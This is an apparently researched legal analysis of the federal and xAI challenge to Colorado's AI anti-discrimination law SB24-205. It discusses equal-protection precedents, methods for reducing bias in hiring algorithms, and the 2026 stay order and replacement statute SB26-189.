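The closest precedent for the government is Reitman v. Mulkey (1967). In 1964, almost two-thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 14, which overrode the state's fair housing laws by amending the state constitution to let property owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. Lincoln and Dorothy Mulkey, a Black couple, sued a landlord in Orange County who had refused to rent them an apartment. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment, 5 to 4, because it would significantly encourage private discrimination and involve the state in it.

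Justice Byron White thought a state could sometimes repeal a law against discrimination. His opinion depended on California having gone further, by writing a right to discriminate into its constitution, where neither the legislature nor any city could restrict it.

Eleven years later, the Court took a narrower view of permission in Flagg Bros. v. Brooks (1978). After a city marshal evicted Shirley Brooks, a warehouse company stored her belongings and threatened to sell them if she did not pay its charges. A New York statute allowed such sales without a court hearing, and Brooks argued that this violated her right to due process. The Court ruled against her, 5 to 3. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the state had not compelled the sale but had only announced when its courts would not interfere with one.

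The two cases are hard to reconcile completely, but Colorado's exemption is much more like New York's statute. SB24-205 created a new kind of liability and exempted some conduct from it. The law also provided that nothing in it "preempts or otherwise affects any right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense". The exemption would have stopped Attorney General Weiser from using SB24-205 against a company for the exempted conduct, but everyone else would have kept their existing rights.

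Those rights are extensive. A man who lost an interview because the Denver company added points to women's scores could sue under Title VII or the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. A white applicant who lost one because of race could also sue under an 1866 federal statute that guarantees equal rights in making contracts. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of majority groups need not meet a higher standard under Title VII. Wharton's *The Colorado AI Act, xAI, and the DOJ* points out that existing anti-discrimination law would still apply to decisions made with AI even if courts struck down state AI laws.

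Colorado's exemption also differs from the federal rules in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989) because it leaves these laws in force. The federal rules allowed but did not require railroads to test workers for drugs and alcohol after certain accidents and safety violations. The Court still treated the tests as government action, partly because the rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts.

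In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), the Supreme Court read Title VII to mean that Congress had itself left some racial preferences outside a ban on discrimination. Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a training program at a Louisiana plant for Black workers, and a white worker who was not selected sued. The Court held that Title VII did not forbid the plan. It added that the case raised no equal protection issue, because the plan involved no state action. Many lawyers doubt that today's Court would read Title VII the same way, but the justices in Weber did not think that leaving a preference out of a statutory ban made the government responsible for companies that used it.

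The United States has a better argument, which does not require it to treat companies as agents of the state. The Equal Protection Clause guarantees the equal protection of the laws. A state that prosecuted only assaults on white people would violate it, even though the attackers were private citizens. Similarly, a state that protected some races from AI discrimination but not others would deny equal protection through its own statute. If SB24-205 had exempted discrimination against white people by name, this argument would very likely succeed, even though other laws still protected them.

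But the argument requires the exemption to distinguish between races, and its text does not do so explicitly. In Crawford v. Los Angeles Board of Education (1982), the Supreme Court wrote that repealing or modifying an anti-discrimination law does not by itself create a racial classification. The government would have to show that "diversity" and "historical discrimination" in practice identify the favored groups. That is plausible for some uses of the exemption, but harder to prove for all of them.

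### How courts treat wider recruiting

If the exemption covers only recruiting, the government also has to explain why recruiting more women or minorities is discrimination. Courts have generally allowed such recruiting as long as the employer then judges everyone by the same standard. In Duffy v. Wolle (1997), a man sued after a federal court in Iowa chose a woman over him for a senior probation job. He argued that the court's efforts to attract female and minority candidates were evidence of bias. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the only harm to white men was having to compete against a larger pool of qualified applicants, which is not a legal injury.

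O'Connor also encouraged Richmond to open its contracts to more firms in ways that did not depend on race, such as simpler bidding procedures, lower bonding requirements and training for disadvantaged entrepreneurs of every race. An AI system that advertised jobs in more places would be a similar measure. A system that looked specifically for women would not be sex-neutral, but the women it found would get only an invitation to apply.

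The D.C. Circuit was less tolerant in its 2001 decision on the FCC's revised recruiting rules. It reasoned that a station with a limited budget would spend more of it reaching minorities, so some white people who would otherwise have heard about a job would miss the chance to compete. This is a reasonable concern about AI systems that choose who sees an advertisement. If the Denver company shows its vacancy only to women, men who would otherwise have seen it lose the chance to compete, not just an advantage over their rivals. Title VII separately forbids job advertisements that indicate a preference based on race or sex.

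But the FCC had pressured stations to recruit by race, while Colorado only allowed companies to do so. The word "expanding" also limits what the exemption allows. A company that adds an advertisement aimed at women to its usual ones expands its applicant pool, but one that replaces its usual advertisements may only be exchanging one group of applicants for another.

The Justice Department has taken a stricter view of recruiting than most courts. In July 2025 guidance to recipients of federal funding, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned that recruiting in places or institutions chosen mainly for their racial makeup could be unlawful. The guidance does not bind courts, but it suggests that the department could challenge the exemption even with the words about pools restored. For that challenge to succeed, the department would have to persuade a court that an invitation to apply is a benefit the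 state may not let companies distribute by race.

### What would remain if the exemption fell

A court that finds one clause of a statute unconstitutional does not usually strike down the whole statute. It asks whether the rest can stand alone, a question called severability. State law governs that question for state statutes. The Supreme Court reversed the Tenth Circuit on this point in Leavitt v. Jane L. (1996), because the appeals court had struck down a valid part of a Utah abortion law along with an invalid one.

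SB24-205 has no severability clause, but a general Colorado statute applies. If one provision is void, the others are presumed to survive unless they are so closely tied to it that the legislature presumably would not have passed them without it, or they are incomplete on their own.

The United States argues that the duties cannot be severed from the exemption. The exemption is part of the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general all depend on that definition. Severing the exemption would also widen the definition, so companies could face penalties for conduct the legislature had chosen not to punish.

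The first point is weak because, without the exemption, the definition would still be complete and every duty would work as before. The second is stronger, but legislators probably would not have given up the entire law to keep a clause on recruiting.

Something similar happened in Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants (2020). Congress had banned most automated calls to cell phones in 1991, then exempted calls to collect government-backed debts in 2015. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption favored one kind of speech, and they asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban. The Court agreed that the exemption was unconstitutional but removed only the exemption, so the consultants still could not make the calls. Colorado's case is slightly harder because Congress added the debt exemption 24 years after the ban, while the diversity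 exemption was in SB24-205 from the start.

xAI could end up in the same position as the consultants. If only the exemption fell, it would still have to use reasonable care, document Grok's risks and report discrimination to Weiser. It would lose an exemption it had no plans to use, along with its best evidence that the law favors one viewpoint. The United States would have removed what it calls a license to discriminate, but the law would restrict AI companies slightly more than before, contrary to the department's stated aim of removing barriers to innovation.

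### How the two claims compare

The first claim has a wider reach than the second, because few other laws contain a clause like the diversity exemption. Barnes & Thornburg concentrates on the first claim when considering the effects beyond Colorado.

Count Two has an important advantage over Count One. Colorado wrote the words "increase diversity" into the statute, so the government does not have to predict that companies will overreact to a neutral duty. If a court finds that those words classify people by race, the state has little evidence to defend them. But the text doesn't help the government establish that classification, since it concerns pools, names no group and leaves other civil rights laws in place. Count Two seems somewhat more likely to succeed than Count One, mainly because a judge could accept it without endangering Title VII, but Colorado would probably lose only one clause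 if it did.

The two claims are also in tension. In Count Two, the government treats favoring a group for the sake of diversity as conduct that SB24-205 would prohibit without the exemption. If so, a company that adjusted its results by race to avoid liability would break the law unless the exemption protected it, which makes it harder to argue in Count One that the law compels such adjustments. The government could answer that the exemption does protect these companies, so the law both pushes them to rebalance their results and excuses them when they do. That answer works only if "expanding" a pool includes choosing who gets the job.

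## What the theory means for methods of reducing bias in AI systems

The legislature wanted companies to find and reduce gaps between groups under SB24-205, but on the federal complaint's theory, doing so discriminates against the people who lose out. A report that an engineer wrote to show that the company was careful could become evidence of a racial motive.

Xiang (2022) had warned that the law might permit biased algorithms and treat corrections to them as illegal discrimination. She cited a rule proposed by the Department of Housing and Urban Development that would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate-impact liability if they used no protected characteristics or close proxies for them. Machine-learning researchers widely consider that approach naive, because the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information.

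Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk and the US government fought an AI anti-discrimination law*, a Guardian article of May 20, describes the federal case as part of a coordinated effort to portray consumer protection as ideological overreach. She traces it to the July 2025 order on "woke AI", which in her view equated bias mitigation with a leftist agenda. This fairly describes what officials said in public, but she doesn't answer the complaint's two counts, which depend on what engineers do with information about race or sex. If a company can shrink a gap between racial groups without treating anyone differently by race, a law can push it to do so without pushing it to discriminate.

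### Three results from one pool of applicants

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 200 interviews. A screening tool ranks them on several inputs, including zip code, which turns out not to predict job performance. The company removes zip code from the inputs, then considers setting a separate passing score for each group.

| Version of the tool | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate divided by A's |
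|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 of 600 (25%) | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 0.50 |
| Zip code removed | 132 of 600 (22%) | 68 of 400 (17%) | 0.77 |
| Separate thresholds | 120 of 600 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 1.00 |

The last column shows the figure that federal agencies compare with 80% under the four-fifths rule, which the New Haven exams failed. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines and is a rule of thumb for enforcement. Title VII itself contains no such number. Courts also ask whether chance could explain a gap, and they usually take a gap of more than two or three standard deviations seriously. The original gap in the example is about 4.8 standard deviations, and without the zip code it is about 1.9. The second version therefore narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap is just below the usual statistical threshold.

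Title VII does not require a ratio of 1.00, so the second version can be lawful under disparate-impact law even if the gap is real, as long as the company can justify the remaining inputs under the three-step test.

The rule of thumb does create a temptation to discriminate, though. If the company moved two interviews from group A to group B, the totals would be 130 and 70 and the ratio would be 0.81. A manager who moved them because of race would have discriminated against two people, yet the company's report would look better. The United States fears that companies will do this on a larger scale.

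### Legal scholars on race-aware methods

The complaint does not examine individual engineering methods, but legal scholars had been doing so for years. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concluded that an employer who builds a race-aware fairness rule into a hiring algorithm has probably committed disparate treatment unless it has a legal justification. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about government agencies. They expect courts to treat the leading methods as "algorithmic affirmative action" and apply strict scrutiny. Both articles were written to defend bias mitigation, which makes their agreement with part of the government's premise more credible.

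Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, replies that the first question is whether a correction discriminates at all. Affirmative action law requires a special justification only after someone has shown discrimination, and she argues that many corrections treat nobody differently because of race. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further on one point, arguing that even using race as an input to a model may not be disparate treatment.

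The table uses the broad form of the complaint's reasoning, which follows Justice Scalia's view that any change made because of its effect on racial outcomes is discriminatory.

| Method | Where group membership comes in | On the government's broad theory | On the scholars' readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes | Audit of results | A first step toward discrimination | Lawful (Kim) |
| Removing proxies | Choice of inputs | Disparate treatment if the gap is the reason | Lawful if the input is unjustified (Kim) |
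| Reweighting data | Training records | Disparate treatment | Lawful for repairing bad data (Kim) |
| Fairness constraint | Goal of training | Disparate treatment | Presumptively disparate treatment (Bent, Ho and Xiang); depends on the aim (Kim) |
| Searching among models | Choice of the finished model | Disparate treatment if the gap is the reason | Lawful if one rule applies to everyone (follows from Kim) |
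| Separate thresholds | Each decision | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment (Hellman, Ho and Xiang); probably unlawful (Kim) |

### Measuring gaps

Amazon's experience shows why companies measure bias in their AI systems. The company trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men. As Bent recounts, the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges, although nobody had programmed it to favor men. Deleting a field for the applicant's sex would not have helped, because the rest of the résumé gave the same information.

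The basic measure is the selection rate, the number selected from a group divided by the number who applied. A company can also compare error rates between groups, such as the false negative rate, which is the share of a group's good candidates whom the tool rejects. If the company has no record of applicants' race, it can estimate race from surnames and addresses.

These measures can conflict. Hellman imagines 100 women and 100 men taking an exam, with 66 of the women and 38 of the men well prepared. Among students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are well prepared, so the grade means nearly the same thing for both groups. Yet 22 of the 38 prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 prepared women. Computer scientists have proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable in most circumstances. When a trait is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect test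 generally cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of error at the same rate for both.

SB24-205 did not specify a measure of bias, which helps the government's case a little because selection rates are the easiest measure to compute. A company knows immediately whom it interviewed, but it may wait years to learn who would have been good at the job.

Measurement alone is the hardest method to challenge because it deprives no one of anything. Kim cites a federal court that rejected a challenge to the race questions on the census because collecting information differs from using it to classify people. But companies rarely collect such data for its own sake, which weakens her argument. In its 2001 broadcasting decision, the D.C. Circuit thought that merely reporting applicants' race to a regulator would push stations to recruit by race. Still, a ban on measurement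 would defeat the government's own purposes, because no one could discover that a tool disfavors white applicants without comparing results by race.

### Removing proxies

To find proxies, a company measures how well each input predicts group membership and how much accuracy the model loses without it. An input that predicts race well but performance badly is an obvious candidate for removal. It is harder to decide whether to remove an input that predicts both, such as commuting distance.

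Lenders already work this way. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial institutions test for discrimination. Many firms first rate a model's risk, giving the closest review to models that most directly affect consumers. They then check whether each input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness" and test whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic.

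The interviewees described this review as a way to prevent disparate *treatment*, because using a close proxy for race can be a disguised way of using race. The broadest version of the federal theory would therefore make a step that lenders take to avoid intentional discrimination legally suspect.

On Scalia's view, the motive is what matters. The company in the example dropped the zip code because of its effect on group B, and 18 fewer people from group A got interviews. Discrimination law condemns neutral rules adopted for racial reasons, such as a diploma requirement that an employer adds to keep Black workers out. Fagan (2025) points out that people on either side of the affirmative action debate can abuse proxies this way. For example, an admissions committee could formally ignore race but rely on variables that track it.

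Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* offers a way to separate these cases. She finds two rules in equal protection law, one against treating people differently by race and one against government action intended to harm a group. A company that drops a useless zip code variable violates neither rule. The weak point is the word "harm", because in a zero-sum contest a judge could describe any deliberate help to group B as deliberate harm to group A.

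Still, the motive test can oddly treat companies with identical tools differently. If two companies each deleted zip code as an input, the one that did so to save storage would be safe, while the one that did so after noticing that it was useless and shut people out would be suspected of discrimination. Kim's reading avoids this problem because she asks whether the rule treats individuals differently. She is less sure about software that automatically removes correlated inputs one after another until the gap disappears, and she thinks a company is safer if it can give a substantive reason for each removal.

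### Changing the data and the training

A company can also leave the inputs alone and change what the model learns from them. The simplest way is to collect more records from a group that the data underrepresents. Another is to give existing records different weights, so that some count more than others in training. A common formula is:

weight = (records in the group × records with that rating) ÷ (all records × records in the group with that rating)

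In an invented set of 1,000 personnel records, 600 are from group A and 400 are from group B. Supervisors rated 500 employees as good, 360 from A and 140 from B. If ratings were unrelated to group, 300 from A and 200 from B would have been rated good. Each good record from A therefore gets a weight of 300/360, or 0.83, and each good record from B gets 200/140, or 1.43. Among the remaining records, those from A get weights above 1 and those from B get weights below 1. In the weighted data, half of each group is rated good.

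This is a repair only if the supervisors' ratings were biased. Kim gives the example of supervisors who consistently rate Black employees lower than equally productive colleagues, and she argues that white applicants have no right to a model that preserves the mistake. In the New Haven case, the Supreme Court didn't object when the test designers deliberately oversampled minority firefighters. But if the ratings were accurate, the weights would introduce an error about the workforce into the model. A company that applies the formula without investigating the ratings can't know whether it has corrected an error or created one.

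A fairness constraint works on the goal of training. An ordinary model minimizes its prediction error. A constrained one minimizes:

prediction error + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|

The company chooses λ, the weight of the penalty for a gap. At zero the gap carries no penalty, and as λ rises the gap shrinks. The company could instead minimize error while keeping the ratio at or above 0.80, which, as Bent notes, would write the four-fifths rule into the algorithm.

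Bent thinks a rejected applicant could prove her case with unusual precision. Programmers would switch off the constraint and run the model again. If the model now selected her, the constraint had caused her rejection, and the employer had included it because of race. The employer would then need a defense, and Bent's main one is that Title VII permits voluntary affirmative action, as the Supreme Court held in *Weber*, the Kaiser Aluminum case. That defense looks weaker in 2026 than in 2020.

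Kim answers that there is no "real" model underneath the constrained one. Designers choose what to predict, which data to use and how to split it, and models that perform equally well often give different results for the same person. Removing one person from the training data can change another person's result. She concludes that a rejected applicant usually cannot show what would have happened if the designers had never thought about race.

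That argument works well against claims about a whole design process, but less well against a single constraint. If a company has kept the same code, data and random settings, it can remove the constraint, retrain the model and see whose results change. Bent's test is then practical, and his conclusion is more convincing than Kim's for a constraint that only targets equal selection rates. But he wrongly treats a generic "race-aware fairness constraint" as representative of every correction.

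Some vendors use race during training but exclude it from the finished model's inputs, and they advertise this as a way to comply with the law. This satisfies a judge who cares only about which inputs the model uses to score an applicant. But the model can infer race from other inputs and favor a group indirectly. It may even reward or penalize people within a group for irrelevant traits that are typical of that group.

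Ho and Xiang propose using the government contracting cases, including *Croson*, to justify explicit corrections. An agency would measure the effect of its own past discrimination and correct only for that. For example, if a university found that its preferences for alumni's children had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it could add 20 points back. The remedial interest Ho and Xiang rely on survived the Harvard decision. But Kim doubts that many agencies will gather proof of their own wrongdoing, which plaintiffs could use against them. The approach also does little for a new company with no history.

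### Choosing among equally accurate models

Because many models perform equally well, a company can instead choose among them. It trains several hundred models that vary in their inputs, settings or random starting points. It discards any model whose error exceeds the best one's by more than a small margin, ε. From the rest, it adopts the model with the highest ratio between the groups' selection rates. That model applies the same rule to every applicant and needs no information about anyone's race to do so.

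The federal theory conflicts directly with Title VII over this method. If choosing a less discriminatory alternative is discrimination under the Constitution, the third step of Title VII's test requires something unconstitutional. Justice Scalia would have accepted that result, but Justice Kennedy tolerated race-conscious test design in the New Haven case, which supports the opposite view.

The best objection to Kim's approach here is about scale. A human test designer might compare two or three exams, but a computer can compare thousands of models. With enough of them, a company could pick one that produces almost any racial balance it wants and call the choice neutral. A generous margin ε also lets the company give up real accuracy to get the balance it wants. And a model that closed the gap on past data may reopen it on new applicants. According to Black and colleagues, lenders vary widely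 in how they search for less discriminatory models, which suggests that no standard practice yet addresses these concerns.

### Separate thresholds and separate tracks

With separate thresholds, the company interviews anyone in group A who scores at least t(A) and anyone in group B who scores at least t(B). In the example, it sets the cutoffs so that 20% of each group passes. Twelve people from group B then get interviews that would have gone to twelve higher-scoring people from group A if the company had only dropped the zip code.

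The government and most of the scholars agree about separate cutoffs. Ho and Xiang compare them to the 20 points that the University of Michigan once gave minority applicants, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2003. Hellman expects separate cutoffs to fail strict scrutiny. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them for employment tests. Kim notes that a tool that scores résumés might not count as a "test" under that provision, but she still thinks a fixed racial distribution of results is probably illegal. If the company has evidence that its score underrates group B, it would do better to fix the score than to defend separate cutoffs as a correction.

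Hellman defends a different use of race. Suppose unstable housing predicts new arrests for white defendants but not for Black ones. A model could then count housing only for white defendants. She argues that this may not be disparate treatment, because the model scores each person only on factors relevant to that person.

Her argument concerns the Constitution, but in hiring, a statute, Title VII, also restricts the use of race. In Bent's hypothetical, a city finds that a written exam predicts success for white firefighters and a field test predicts it for the other firefighters. If the city weights the two parts differently by race, it violates Title VII, no matter how good its evidence is. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, also question whether separate tracks differ morally from separate thresholds.

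Courts have also resisted accurate generalizations about groups. In Craig v. Boren (1976), Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men with figures showing that 2% of young men, but only 0.18% of young women, had been arrested for drunk driving. The Supreme Court still struck the law down. Under Hellman's tracks, two defendants with the same record would get different scores because of their race, and the current Court would probably call that a racial classification. The drawback of leaving race out is that the model must use one average pattern for everyone, which will fit the smaller group worse.

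### The charge of false results

Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate's complaint that such laws force models to produce "false results" is partly a claim about accuracy, and it has some basis in mathematics. A model trained only to minimize error will fit its data at least as well as the same model under an extra constraint, and Bent accepts that fairness constraints reduce accuracy.

But a model has to lose accuracy to become fairer only if it already has the best available trade-off between the two. Ho and Xiang picture these trade-offs as a curve, and many models lie below it and can improve on both. Removing an uninformative zip code doesn't reduce accuracy. Separate thresholds don't change any score, so they don't make a prediction false, though they may be objectionable for other reasons.

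Accuracy also depends on what the model predicts. Kim describes a health care algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their medical costs. Black patients with the same score as white patients were sicker, because the health system had spent less on them. When researchers retrained the model to predict chronic illness instead, it remained about as predictive, and the racial gap shrank substantially.

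In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had commercial and open language models screen résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes. They added realistic details such as a description of the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black over white candidates and women over men. They then located the patterns in the open models' internal activity that tracked race and sex, and neutralized them. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

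That result weakens both sides' usual assumptions. The correction required knowing people's race and sex, and it would have helped white men. It's hard to see why a company that made the correction would be discriminating.

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) does not clearly support either side. It covers about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model used neither race nor sex. Loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less profit than others, which means those borrowers had received relatively favorable terms. The model had underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. It produced these false results while ignoring race and sex, as the government wants companies to do. Including both characteristics would have corrected the errors. The correction would also have raised costs for Black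 borrowers, so a company that only tried to equalize approval rates could have made its errors worse.

### Whether neutral systems need correction

The lending study also shows why leaving race out of a model is little evidence that the model is unbiased. An auditor who controlled for every input in the lender's model would find no separate effect of race, because race was not an input. That test would miss inputs that carry racial information and errors that fall mainly on one group.

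Language models can make different recommendations based on race even when nobody has asked them to consider it. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, randomly assigned races and credit scores to real mortgage applications and asked models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, according to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. In an early version of the study, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the model to use no bias eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates.

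This experiment told the models each applicant's race, which a lender's software would not normally do. Bowen and colleagues reply that an explicit label should be easy for a model to ignore, and they worry that bias through names or neighborhoods would be harder to detect. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these studies, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

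Other tests find bias in the opposite direction. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 22 language models pairs of résumés for 70 professions and swapped the male and female names between them. In his 2025 results, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. In *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (2026), a later study for the Manhattan Institute, he swapped both sex and ethnicity in decisions about promotions, college places, layoffs, evictions and deportations, and again found that these details can influence the models.

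The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task. A company can't assume that an uncorrected system is neutral, or that it knows in advance which group a correction will help.

### A defense of the government's view

The government's concern is compatible with all of this. A gap can come from a bad input, biased ratings or real differences in training and experience, and a company often can't tell which. Investigating the cause takes time and expertise, while adding a constraint takes a few lines of code and reliably narrows the gap whatever its cause. A law that holds companies responsible for gaps will therefore lead some of them to use the constraint.

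Automation makes this problem worse than it was with written exams. New Haven had to throw out its exam results in public, and the firefighters who lost promotions knew they had. When a company raises λ, the twelve people in group A who lose interviews will never learn that a different setting would have selected them. Bent's test helps only those who sue and obtain the code. Someone who believes that each applicant should be judged on his or her own record therefore has good reason to want a firm rule in advance.

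A rule against using race at all would also be clearer and easier for engineers to follow than Kim's approach. She would have courts ask how race entered the design, whether the designers had substantive reasons, and whether they aimed at fixed proportions. Engineers can't get a judge's answers to those questions before they release a model.

A clear rule against using race would not by itself prohibit dropping the zip code. It would rule out separate thresholds and probably a constraint on selection rates, both of which Title VII already restricts. To prohibit the other methods, the government has to forbid companies even to notice race when choosing a neutral rule. Ho and Xiang warned that this kind of legal risk could lead agencies to ignore bias. A company in that position would keep the tool that selects 25% of one group and 12.5% of the other for interviews, and could not learn that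 a useless input had caused much of the difference.

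## The enforcement stay, the repeal and the pending case, April to December 2026

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. On April 24, 2026, the day the United States became a party, it joined xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in asking the court to pause the case. They pointed out that the legislature might replace SB24-205 before it was due to take effect on June 30.

### The order of April 27

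Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, who handles preliminary matters in the case for Chief Judge Domenico, granted the request three days later. His order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, has four main terms:

- Weiser may not begin enforcement, or even open an investigation, over any violation of SB24-205 that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block the law while the lawsuit continues.
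- The same protection applies to violations of any law passed in the 2026 session that replaces or amends SB24-205.
- xAI must file its motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after the final adoption of rules implementing SB24-205 or its replacement.
- All other deadlines wait for the ruling on xAI's motion. They include the June 12 deadline for Weiser to answer xAI's complaint.

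The protection depends on when a violation occurs, not when the attorney general discovers it. If the court ruled on March 1, 2027, for example, the attorney general could enforce the law against violations from March 16 onward, but the order would still bar action over earlier ones.

Chung's order forbids enforcement of the law without limiting the ban to particular developers or deployers, so on its face it covers all of them. Cooper and colleagues describe the arrangement as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, and the parties may have had xAI mainly in mind.

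The 28-day deadline has also caused confusion. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) and HR Dive (2026) reported that either final rules or new legislation would start the 28 days. On that reading, xAI's deadline would have been June 11, four weeks after the governor signed the replacement. xAI filed nothing by then and nobody complained to the court, which suggests that the parties are waiting for the rules.

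Law360's headline, "Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law", listed in its *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), was more accurate than those that said a judge had blocked the law. To win a preliminary injunction, xAI would have to show that it would probably win the case and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Chung considered neither. He found that a stay would not prejudice xAI, would save the parties and the court time and money, would not hurt anyone outside the case, and was in the public interest. Federal judges in Colorado weigh much the same factors when deciding whether to pause any lawsuit. The order therefore gives no indication of whether SB24-205 violates equal protection.

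Chung's finding about people outside the case is debatable, and he did not explain it. From June 30, the woman whom the Denver company's screener rejected would have had a right to an explanation and an appeal, and Weiser was the only official who could enforce it. But no one in court spoke for job applicants.

### What SB26-189 kept and dropped

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, four days after the stay. According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored SB24-205, also sponsored its replacement.

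The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output that helps someone make a decision about a person. Its main duties apply when that output materially influences a consequential decision. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed differs from SB24-205 on nearly every point in dispute:

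| | SB24-205 | SB26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Required of most deployers | None |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | None |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, data, limitations and tests for discrimination | Uses, categories of data, known limitations and risks |
| Notice before a decision | Use and purpose of the system | Use of the system; a prominent public notice is enough |
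| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the system's contribution and the data | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; details of the data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Liability for discrimination | State penalties, as well as existing law | Existing law, with fault divided between developer and deployer |

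SB26-189 would not require the Denver company to measure its 16-point gap between men and women. The company would still have to tell the rejected woman what part the screener played, but would no longer have to give her the principal reasons for her rejection. She could correct wrong facts about herself, though not the score the screener gave her. If she asked for human review, the reviewer would need training, authority to reverse the decision and access to the primary evidence, and could not default to the screener's output.

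Law firms' summaries of the law do not always match its text. Davis Polk says the legislature dropped "detailed consumer disclosures," although applicants can still ask for the system's name, its developer and the sources of their data. The firm also says the January 1, 2027 start date depends on Weiser finishing his rules, but the statute contains no such condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit might delay the start date. Chung's order in that case stops the attorney general from enforcing the law but doesn't postpone companies' duties under it.

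The new law, SB26-189, may be tougher on developers when it comes to liability. A developer "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws if its system materially influenced a discriminatory decision and the customer used it as intended. A rejected job applicant could therefore bring a claim under those laws against the software vendor as well as the employer, each for its share of the fault. The vendor could not shift its share to the employer by contract, because the new law voids such clauses. But SB26-189 gives applicants no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, if he thinks it can be fixed.

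The legislature made almost the whole act, including the repeal of SB24-205, effective on January 1, 2027, but the act does not change the old law's start date of June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, SB24-205 took effect that day and remains in force until the end of the year, though hardly anyone treats it that way. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, calls the old law "never implemented". That is right in practice, because Chung's order prevents enforcement and, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Weiser had separately confirmed that he would not enforce the law over the summer.

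### Whether the lawsuit caused the repeal

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lawsuit influenced the repeal. Three weeks after the United States joined the case, Polis signed a law with neither of the features the federal complaint attacked. When Chung issued his order, the session had about two weeks left and nobody had formally introduced a bill. Legislators had failed twice in 2025 to agree on a rewrite, so they might have failed again without outside pressure.

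But Polis's working group had already dropped both features from its draft by March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued, and SB26-189 follows that draft. The legislature kept the requirement that developers give their customers documentation, which xAI had attacked and the working group had not removed. Legislators writing mainly to satisfy the plaintiffs would have had good reason to reconsider it.

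The bill's late introduction is weak evidence too. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told Bloomberg Government that waiting until the end of a session was "par for the course" for such a complex subject, and she predicted that a rewrite would pass before June 30. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the new bill, called it the product of "years of work".

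Once the stay prevented Weiser from enforcing SB24-205, legislators could have let the session end without exposing any company to penalties on June 30, but they passed the replacement anyway. Opposition within Colorado, which began with Polis's signing letter in 2024, therefore explains the repeal better than the lawsuit does. The lawsuit may have helped preserve the compromise in the last weeks, but that is a guess.

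### The rules that will restart the case

SB26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. They must cover explanations to rejected consumers and those consumers' rights to correction and human review. Weiser's office took informal comments until July 13 and filed a draft on August 11, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also implement a separate 2026 law on chatbot safety.

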